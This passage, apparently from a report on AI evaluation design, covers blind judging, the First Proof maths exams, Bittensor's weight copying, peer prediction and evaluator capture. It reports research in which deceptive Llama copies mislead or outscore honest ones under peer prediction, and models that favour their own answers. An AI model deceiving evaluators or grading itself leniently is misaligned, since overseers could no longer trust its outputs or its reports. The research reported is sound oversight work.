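The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that names matter, but it is too small to show that they don't. Pardasani and Singh cite stronger grounds for concern, including a 2025 study in which models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Removing the name may not solve that problem, because answers can reveal which model wrote them, as they can on Chatbot Arena.

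Pardasani and Singh also built a demonstration in which the judge's software withholds the author's name until a blockchain has recorded the hash of the score. The record shows that the software revealed the name after the score was recorded, but it can't rule out that someone gave the judge the name earlier by another route.

### What TRUST has measured

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses commit-and-reveal in a larger system for auditing a model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. Software splits the reasoning into small steps and sends each step to a program, a panel of language models or a panel of human experts. The auditors vote without seeing the whole text, which protects the developer's methods. A second *TRUST* paper (Huang, Tan and colleagues, April 2026) extends the design to leaderboards, data labelling and the supervision of AI agents, with votes weighted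 by the auditors' deposits.

The main measurements of auditing come from the 2025 paper:

| Experiment | TRUST | Best group alternative | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 200 samples of reasoning | 72.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| The same, with 20% of votes flipped | 63.4% | 61.4% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy on 200 questions in a test for favouritism | 34.1% | 30.5% | 60.9% |
| F1 score on 10 school mathematics problems | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

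TRUST's advantage in the first experiment is modest. Huang and colleagues write that it widens as more votes are corrupted, but their figures show it narrowing from 3.7 points to 2.0. They simulated the corruption by flipping votes at random, which is easier to resist than a coordinated attack.

In the favouritism test, GPT-OSS-20B working alone was far more accurate than TRUST. But it was also heavily biased, approving its own reasoning at a rate 44 points higher than another model's. TRUST avoided that bias but judged only about a third of the cases correctly.

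The last experiment used 15 doctoral students in computer science. TRUST scored 0.89 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while people working without it scored 0.77. But TRUST's score fell to 0.40 when the software cut the reasoning into random or fixed-length pieces instead of logical steps. Whoever controls the splitting can therefore strongly influence the result, however many auditors vote afterwards.

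The 2026 paper overstates how often a human panel would approve a sound step. Huang and colleagues consider five experts, at least four of whom must approve, and assume that one expert in ten is dishonest and that the honest ones make mistakes 30% of the time. They calculate that the panel would pass a sound step 84.7% of the time, but their own formula gives 39%, since each member votes correctly with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Requiring only three votes would raise the pass rate for sound steps to 73%, but would also make it easier for bad reasoning to pass.

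The leaderboard is still a proposal and has no results. Its sponsors would commit to encrypted tests, and developers would register a fingerprint of the exact model they enter. Independent computers would run the model, and auditors would grade the answers without knowing its name. The fingerprint would have exposed the kind of substitution Meta made with Llama 4, because anyone could have compared it with the downloadable model. It would help less with closed models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Developers of closed models would also have to give their weights to strangers. Everyone who ran a model, open or closed, would see the questions.

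### Testing every model at once or on demand

Commitments can't make scores from different dates comparable. Wohnig and colleagues say the fairest score requires tests that exist before the model's release and stay secret until the exam. It also requires all models to take the exam at the same time, and the questions must not be reused.

A synchronised exam can meet both conditions, but developers have to wait for the next one. Results from different exams are also hard to compare. If one model scores 70 in March and another scores 75 in June, the second may be better or the June exam may have been easier.

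Scoring on demand is faster, but a developer may already know the live questions from testing an earlier model. PeerBench therefore treats a new model's first score as preliminary and expects it to become fair once all the older tests have retired. If the pool holds 100 tests and contributors supply five a week, replacing them all takes at least 20 weeks. By then, every test in the pool was written after the model arrived, and contributors may have picked questions they knew the model would get wrong.

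Choosing questions this way can distort a ranking even if nobody intends it. Wohnig and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, includes only those that five models had failed. Suppose models A and B each solve half of all questions, independently of each other. If an exam keeps only the questions that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 50%. New models will therefore look better than the five used to select the questions.

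PeerBench plans to reserve some tests for synchronised exams and use the rest for scoring on demand. Each score would carry a label showing which method produced it. The prototype prioritises scoring on demand.

### First Proof

First Proof, a series of mathematics exams, has tried two ways of running a synchronised test. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that they had solved in their own research but never made public. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system. At the same time, they posted encrypted answers, which worked much like a cryptographic commitment, and planned to release the answers about a week later.

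This open format made the results hard to verify. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much people had helped the AI.

They therefore ran the second exam themselves, testing and grading four systems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Nature reports that 30 mathematicians vetted the answers. The best model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. First Proof gained credibility by giving up some of its decentralisation, because one organisation now ran the exam, although many mathematicians still wrote and graded it.

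Grading was difficult even for experts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) selected for reuse the proofs on which the referees had agreed. After it left out one error-prone system, only 16 of about 30 proofs qualified.

The third exam, in October 2026, gave each of five systems one attempt and 24 hours. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining these results with the second exam's, because the problems and scoring rules had changed. Conditions also varied within the third exam. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) mentions that the top three systems could search the web, which may partly explain their lead.

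### The cost of new questions

Each First Proof exam had ten questions, so each question was worth 10% of the score. A larger exam would be more precise, but Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. If each wrote three a year, an exam with 100 new questions a month would need 400 mathematicians. If each question also needed three reviewers, as tests on PeerBench do, the exam would require 3,600 reviews a year. Questions that a program can grade take less work, though someone still has to write them and check that they are sound.

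Trying out new questions can also expose them. Before the first exam, the organisers tested about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off the setting that allows training on users' data, but Google still kept them for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Wohnig and colleagues suggest paying for PeerBench with submission fees and public money, and having an established body such as NIST host it. Retired questions would keep some value because developers could practise on them. If contributions still fell short, the organisers would have to hold fewer exams, make them smaller or reuse questions. Fees from developers would create the same risk of evaluator capture as Arena's income. The first First Proof exam avoided this risk because its organisers worked without funding and had no ties to AI companies during the project.

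## Paying evaluators for agreement: token networks and peer prediction

A network that tests AI systems every day has to pay its evaluators. They may be anonymous, and they could invent scores and still get paid. When nobody knows the right score, the network can only compare evaluators with each other, and the simplest rule is to pay those who agree. PeerBench's reviewers gain reputation in much the same way.

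Bittensor has tried this on a large scale with real money. It is a marketplace for AI services rather than a benchmark, but it relies on anonymous evaluators who continuously score AI systems.

### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, each a separate market for one AI task, such as generating text or images. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) explains that miners on a subnet do the task and validators score their work. Bittensor regularly creates new tokens, called TAO, to pay them. A subnet's miners together receive 41% of its rewards, its validators another 41%, and its owner 18%. In March 2026 the network was paying out about $1.2 million a day. Other holders of TAO can delegate tokens to a validator in return for a share of its earnings.

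A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its delegators have deposited. The rules for combining scores, which Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out, are a form of stake-weighted consensus:

1. Each validator divides its points among the miners.
2. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. This is the stake-weighted median.
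3. It cuts any higher score down to the median and leaves lower scores alone.
4. It adds up the remaining points, weighted by stake, and divides the miners' pay in proportion.
5. Each validator earns a share of the pay that goes to the miners it supported. Points above the median earn it less, or nothing if the subnet applies the full penalty.

Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake, and each divides 100 points between miners X and Y. If we apply the full penalty and ignore Bittensor's averaging over time, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake multiplied by the points it has left after the cut.

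| Validator | Stake | Points for X | Points for Y | Points left | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70 | 30 | 100 | 72.7% |
| B | 25% | 30 | 70 | 60 | 18.2% |
| C | 15% | 20 | 80 | 50 | 9.1% |

A holds more than half of the stake, so A's score is the median for both miners, whatever B and C measured. If Y is the better miner, B and C are right, but the software's rule for removing exaggerated scores still cuts both of their scores for Y to 30. A simple stake-weighted average would have given X 52.5% of the miners' pay and Y 47.5%. After the cut, X gets 63.6% and Y gets 36.4%.

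The rule does protect against a dishonest minority. If A were honest and C gave all its points to a useless miner of its own, the cut would cancel most of them. In a longer document, also called *Yuma Consensus*, Bittensor guarantees this protection only when honest validators hold most of the stake. Its simulations use 64 validators with fairly similar stakes, so the largest would hold only about 3%. Even with an honest majority, ordinary disagreement weakens the protection. If honest validators hold 60% of the stake and all score alike, honest miners must supply 60% of the useful work for the honest side to keep its share. If scores vary widely, that figure rises to 73%, because exaggerated scores are harder to distinguish from sincere differences of opinion.

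### Why it pays to copy

In the example, C could save the cost of testing by submitting A's scores instead. None of its 100 points would be cut, and its share of the validators' pay would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organisation that then led Bittensor's development, proves a more general version of this. Under simplifying assumptions, a validator earns the most in a single round by reporting exactly the consensus. Many large validators did this by waiting for the others' scores to appear on the blockchain and submitting the median. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that these copiers earned more per token than any single honest validator, because an honest validator always disagrees with the others a little. If most validators copy, the few that don't do all the real evaluation, although the records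 still show many evaluators.

Bittensor responded by letting subnets temporarily hide new scores, using a version of commit-and-reveal, so that copiers can only copy old ones. Opentensor used past data from 30 subnets to simulate a copier with 5% of the stake. Hiding scores for up to about a day reduced the copier's earnings per token below those of the median validator on 20 of the 30 subnets.

Even on those 20 subnets, copying could be worthwhile. Validators kept an 18% commission on their delegators' earnings by default, so a copier would do better as a delegator only if its earnings fell to 82% of the median. That didn't happen on any of the 30 subnets. Good new miners also take longer to gain recognition when delays are longer.

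The delay works only if miners' relative performance changes during it. Bittensor concedes that when the rankings stay the same, old scores remain accurate enough to copy. This would be a serious problem for a network that rated finished AI models, because a model with fixed weights will perform about as well next week as it did last week. A copier could reuse the old ranking for as long as the same models were competing.

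The *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a further fix, an optional update that stops penalising small validators for their size. According to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, TrustedStake, a company that places customers' tokens with validators, now calls the difference in earnings between copiers and honest validators negligible, though it has an interest in reassuring its customers. Even if it is right, copiers still make more profit because they don't pay for any testing.

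### How concentrated the stake was

Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) measured how far Bittensor was from the evenly spread network in its simulations. They collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets active at the time, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. On the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets held most of the stake.

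The 90% figure overstates the concentration of voting power because it includes miners, who don't vote on scores. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. In Lui and Sun's daily snapshots, 1% to 2% of wallets typically held a majority of the stake, which is about three to five wallets on a full subnet of 256 participants. Some of that stake came from delegators, but the validator still decides how to score. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

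Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake much more closely than performance:

| Correlation with rewards | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| "Performance" | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor pays for wealth rather than quality. Validators' earnings depend on their stake by design, since the formula multiplies their points by their stake. The link between stake and earnings is more surprising for miners, whose own stake doesn't enter the formula. They write that stake drives miners' earnings, but successful miners could instead have large stakes because they leave their earnings on deposit.

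The larger problem is that the performance measure is a measure of agreement. Bittensor calculates a miner's "trust" as the share of its stake-weighted points that remains after the cut. If every validator gives a mediocre miner two points, none are cut, so the miner has perfect trust but earns very little. A weak correlation between trust and pay would therefore appear even in a network that rewarded quality perfectly. The study provides good evidence of who controlled the scores but little evidence of whether they were right.

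Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for agreeing with the consensus, but this could backfire because copiers agree with it most. Their proposal to limit stake is more promising. Ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. A large holder might get around this by dividing its tokens among several wallets, though places on a subnet are limited. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they have a commercial interest in how Bittensor compares with its rivals, but their data come from public blockchain records that others can check.

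### Bittensor since February 2025

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before the network changed how it funds subnets. Until the change, the 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet received. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, and investors influence its funding by buying and selling that token. At first, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on its token's price. Since November 2025, it has depended on how much TAO investors move into or out of the subnet. Validators still score the miners within each subnet.

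Token prices are an imperfect proxy for the quality of a subnet's AI work. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, found that the tokens of small subnets returned about 1 percentage point a day more than those of large ones. He attributes this partly to a mechanical effect, in which the same amount of reinvested rewards moves the price more in a small market than in a large one. If he is right, halving the supply of new TAO should halve the difference. When Bittensor did this in December 2025, the difference fell from 1.17 points to 0.51.

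Subnets have also adapted to the November rule. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* reports that some now spend most or all of their revenue on buying back their own tokens, which counts as money coming in. Others destroy their miners' rewards so that miners have fewer tokens to sell. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of those rewards, so a miner's score there had almost no effect on its pay from the network, however carefully the validators had tested that miner.

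Ownership is still concentrated. Gaspar reports that on many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the tokens in circulation. This measures investors' holdings rather than validators' votes, so it doesn't directly update Lui and Sun's figures. Gaspar discloses that he would benefit from greater interest in Bittensor, but he had little reason to exaggerate this problem.

A few people also control the software. Three employees of the Opentensor Foundation hold keys to the blockchain, and any two of them can change or pause it without a vote by token holders, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*. Covenant, a company that ran three of the leading subnets, left Bittensor in April 2026, complaining that co-founder Jacob Steeves had too much control. Steeves disputed many of Covenant's allegations. In February he was aiming for fully decentralised governance by the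 end of 2026, but his June roadmap moved the target to about December 2027.

### Rewarding information instead of agreement

Peer prediction is a more careful way to pay evaluators when there is no known right answer. It rewards a report for helping to predict what someone else will report. An evaluator shouldn't earn anything for agreement that would have happened by chance. Opentensor recommends this approach for subjective tasks and describes a version for judges who each assess several items:

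pay = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and two judges are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They give the same verdict on an answer 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. Their verdicts on two different answers match 50% of the time by chance. The formula subtracts the second rate from the first, so honest judges earn an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per answer.

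Now suppose both judges say "good" every time without reading anything. If the network paid for simple agreement, they would earn 1 per answer, compared with 0.68 for honest work. Under peer prediction, they earn nothing, because they also agree about different answers 100% of the time.

In this uninformative equilibrium, neither judge can gain by changing strategy alone. If one always says "good", the other earns zero even by reading carefully. Peer prediction doesn't eliminate this outcome but makes it less profitable than honesty. If reading an answer costs more than 0.18, the judges will still prefer not to read.

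Honesty is the best strategy only if a judge expects the others to be honest too, and it can fail if judges coordinate or pay each other to agree. The original method, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, also requires everyone to know in advance how the judges' opinions are statistically related. The version above avoids this by estimating chance agreement from different items.

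### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to evaluate language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert saw receives the score:

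score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

In the two-judge example, learning that one judge said "good" raises the probability that the other also said "good" from 50% to 68%, so the score is positive if the other did. An answer that misleads the expert gets a negative score. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then averages the results.

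Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants have the same beliefs about how the answers are related, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. If beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large groups of participants and experts drawn from the same population. Neither result ensures accuracy, because a model that believes something false should still report it, and can score well if other models believe it too.

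The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model with 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

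Another experiment compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. A direct judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction distinguished the two versions well even when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it tended to improve as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, whereas a weak one depends on the answer it sees, so a deceptive answer harms its prediction more. They found the same trend with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had made misleading, without any instruction to deceive.

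Detection was far from perfect on individual questions. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, where guessing would give 50%. The highest rate came from an expert larger than the participants, and the lowest from an expert smaller than them.

Results also depended on the subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology but 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so peer prediction would tend to rank less accurate models higher there. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers, but this means the method still needs some trusted answers. The participants were models from 2024, much weaker than current ones, so the experiments don't show how well peer prediction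 would resist deception by a frontier model.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

Adding evaluators helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If all five run the same model and make identical mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, even though the judges agree perfectly.

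Partial overlap is costly too. If the errors of n judges all have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 3.3. Adding thousands more would barely change that figure.

Qiu and colleagues showed that similar deceptive models can outscore honest ones. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions, some under instructions to deceive, and a 7-billion-parameter expert assessed them. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. Although the copies answered separately, their deceptive answers were apparently similar enough that each helped the expert predict the others. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were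 deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

Qiu and colleagues also ran tests with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Peer prediction still worked better with weaker experts, so its success doesn't come only from rewarding similarity to an honest majority. But different families can share a mistake, for example if they learned it from the same web pages.

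Judges can also share a shortcut. Suppose half of the answers are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If both judges report only whether an answer is long, their reports always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers. Peer prediction pays them 0.50 per answer, nearly three times what they would earn by reading honestly. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because length varies between answers. The theorem behind the language-model experiments doesn't cover this case, since it assumes each participant has only one private opinion and no easier alternative to report.

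Paying for agreement can even create this kind of similarity. If most validators on a Bittensor subnet graded miners with the same language model, a validator that switched to a more accurate one would disagree with the others more often and could earn less. It would have a reason to keep using the popular model, even though the network would gain more from a different opinion.

One way to discourage shortcuts is to mix in some items with known answers. Opentensor suggests penalties inversely proportional to how often these checks appear, but leaves the idea for future work. In the example, suppose one answer in 20 is a check. A judge who goes by length earns 0.32 more per answer than an honest judge, but fails half of the checks, while the honest judge fails a fifth. The penalty for a failed check would have to be more than 21 to make the shortcut unprofitable. That penalty would take about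 0.21 per answer from an honest judge, more than the 0.18 it earns, so the network would also have to raise everyone's basic pay. It would also need a trusted party to supply the known answers and keep them secret from the judges.

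## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Outside token networks, the company being evaluated usually chooses and pays the evaluator. Audits of company accounts, bond ratings and many food-safety checks work this way. An evaluator can become lenient without being bribed, because it may lose the client if it writes an honest but unwelcome report.

The strongest evidence that a different arrangement produces more honest reports comes from pollution audits in India.

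### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

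Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these private audits. They randomly moved 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
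- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

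Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found only 41% within it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
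| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. It also cut pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

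The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were far above it. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% above it.

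Under each system, about three in ten plants submitted no audit report in a typical year. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but there are signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were less likely than others to submit a report.

### Why one part may not be enough

The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system, or from higher income making auditors more careful in general.

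The evidence is clearest for paying auditors for accuracy. When this began at the start of the second year, the pollution they reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This comparison relies on timing rather than random assignment, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Tentative evidence also supports the repeat measurements. After the colleges had checked an audit firm's work at one plant under the old system, the firm's readings at other plants under that system became more accurate.

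Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform reinforce each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat measurements. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. An auditor who receives a higher fee without any checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Copying only one part could therefore achieve much less than the whole reform.

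Repeat measurements also work better against auditors who cheat often. If the colleges check 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked, compared with 36% for an auditor who falsifies two. An AI evaluator might carry out only a few large evaluations a year, so an overseer would have to check a larger share of its work to deter it equally well.

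The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections and reported preliminary results to one of the trial's funders in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Raising inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimates for audits and inspections are too uncertain to prove that better audits work better than more inspections, but the small drop in pollution is a reason not to assume that more frequent checks will be enough.

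The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. Checking was also easier than it often is in AI evaluation, because two teams with the same equipment can measure the same chimney. An overseer can similarly repeat a benchmark if it has the same model version and settings. But when experts search a model for dangerous behaviour, two honest teams may find different problems, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of cheating.

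### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

Licensing more evaluators sounds like an obvious way to avoid depending on a single one. Whether it helps depends on who chooses among them.

Suppose a model should fail a safety test, but five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If an outside body assigns one evaluator, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can try all five and publish any pass it gets, the chance rises to 67%. If all five must report and the majority decides, the chance is only 6%. The evaluators are equally honest and accurate in all three cases. In the second case, the developer gains in the same way as one that tests many private variants on Chatbot Arena, except that it selects the evaluator instead of the model.

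Evaluators also have a reason to be more lenient when clients can leave. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The study is observational, so areas with many facilities could differ in other ways, but the loss of these customers is consistent with facilities competing by being lenient.

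Bennett and colleagues argue that competition through leniency is particularly likely when rules restrict competition on price. This qualifies the Gujarat results. A flat fee protected auditors from having to cut corners, but if plants had still chosen their own auditors, leniency would have been one of the few ways left to compete.

Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the industry, until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from the two older agencies then rose, tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, had suggested in a 2007 memo that competition might penalise quality. He wrote that issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades, according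 to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014).

S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, while Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares how the two agencies rated the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase came from bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

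Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies from 2011 with similar findings. One found that an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from an investor-paid agency's when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings of complex debt securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings.

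Having many evaluators is not harmful in itself. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active, and audits became more honest at the plants that could no longer choose between them. Several evaluators can check each other if the developer can neither pick one nor hide the others' results, although they will still miss the same things if they share methods.

### What reputation can do

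The opposite argument is that an agency will stay honest, even though issuers pay it, if it has enough to lose from a damaged reputation. Investors may stop trusting an agency whose ratings turn out to be wrong, and an agency with few competitors has large profits to lose. More competition reduces those profits and so weakens the incentive to stay honest, which is one explanation for what happened when Fitch grew.

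The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Bae and colleagues (2015) found that the link between Fitch's growth and inflated corporate ratings depended on how researchers account for differences between industries. The study of Fitch's growth is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, in which researchers randomly selected which plants could choose their auditors.

In Gujarat too, the researchers found some evidence in a companion study that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even when plants chose them. But auditors under the old system falsely passed 29% of readings. Duflo and colleagues add that recent American history gives little reason to expect a concentrated market to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

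Reputation probably works best as a check on AI evaluators where mistakes are easy to discover. Programmers will soon notice if a model with an excellent coding score can't fix ordinary bugs. But if an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, the mistake may stay hidden until someone misuses the model, and by then the evaluator may have earned years of fees. Reputation is therefore least useful for the safety tests where an error could do the most harm.

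### How AI developers hire evaluators

Outside evaluations of leading AI models typically happen when a developer volunteers for one, or commissions and pays for it, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Either way, the developer controls the terms. Some developers have reportedly limited what evaluators could learn about a model and demanded results in very little time.

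*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who share confidential information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. It adds that the developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

Readers of evaluation results usually can't tell how independent the evaluator was. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 and scored their disclosure of various facts from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive). How the evaluators were chosen and paid had the lowest average score, 0.15, followed by the evaluators' access and resources, at 0.35.

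The 0.15 comes from three developers' reports that gave minimal information about selection and pay. The seven reports from METR, the research group Apollo Research and government AI institutes all scored zero. A zero doesn't mean that money influenced the evaluations, and a government institute's funding may be obvious without disclosure. Staufer and colleagues assessed only what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations.

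In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing evaluators with "employee-like" privileges inside their companies to examine models before release. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. They also worry that the arrangement will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal.

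An evaluator inside the company can more easily notice that the developer has supplied a different model from the one it plans to sell, or has left out an unfavourable test. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator still fears losing the contract. An outside body could instead choose and pay the evaluators who work inside the company.

### A simulation of an evaluator that sells submissions

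Arena sells evaluations of models that it also ranks. Dave and colleagues explored this kind of conflict in their simulation of the evaluation market. They turned the evaluator into a company that charged for each submission and attracted investment. A developer could submit a model up to ten times a month, and only its highest score counted. Paying developers also got early information about how new benchmarks weighted different abilities.

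The researchers ran this version twice with language models playing the main roles, and compared each run with a matching one without the paid service. The average gap between published scores and customer satisfaction was larger with the service by 0.011 in the first pair and 0.008 in the second, a mean of about 0.010, or one point on a 100-point scale. Dave and colleagues conclude that two runs can indicate the direction of an effect but not its size. Even the direction is uncertain, because if the service had no effect, the gap would still be larger in both pairs a quarter of the time by chance.

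Part of the widening also follows from how the model is set up, because extra submissions raise a developer's best score through luck. The researchers removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which maximised this effect.

Other results were less consistent. The two runs produced a slightly less concentrated market, but 30 runs with simple rule-following developers tended towards more concentration, though not significantly. One developer gained an average of 8 percentage points of market share with the paid service while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

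The simulated evaluator never rewrites a test or softens a finding to keep a customer, so the runs show how paid submissions and early access could mislead customers even if the evaluator scores everyone honestly. They don't test the more direct capture that appeared in Gujarat, where auditors falsified readings.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, set out minimum conditions for independent evaluation in its AEF-1 standard. Dave and colleagues note that these conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal.

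Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate relative directly hold shares in it. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. American law places similar limits on financial auditors, because lucrative side work can make an auditor reluctant to upset a client.

These rules block the most obvious forms of influence, but an evaluator may still hope for repeat business. Suppose it earns the same fee whatever it reports, and its client normally renews the contract each year with a probability of 90%. Each renewal is then worth an average of ten years' fees, counting the year it covers. If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, the evaluator loses an average of four years' fees.

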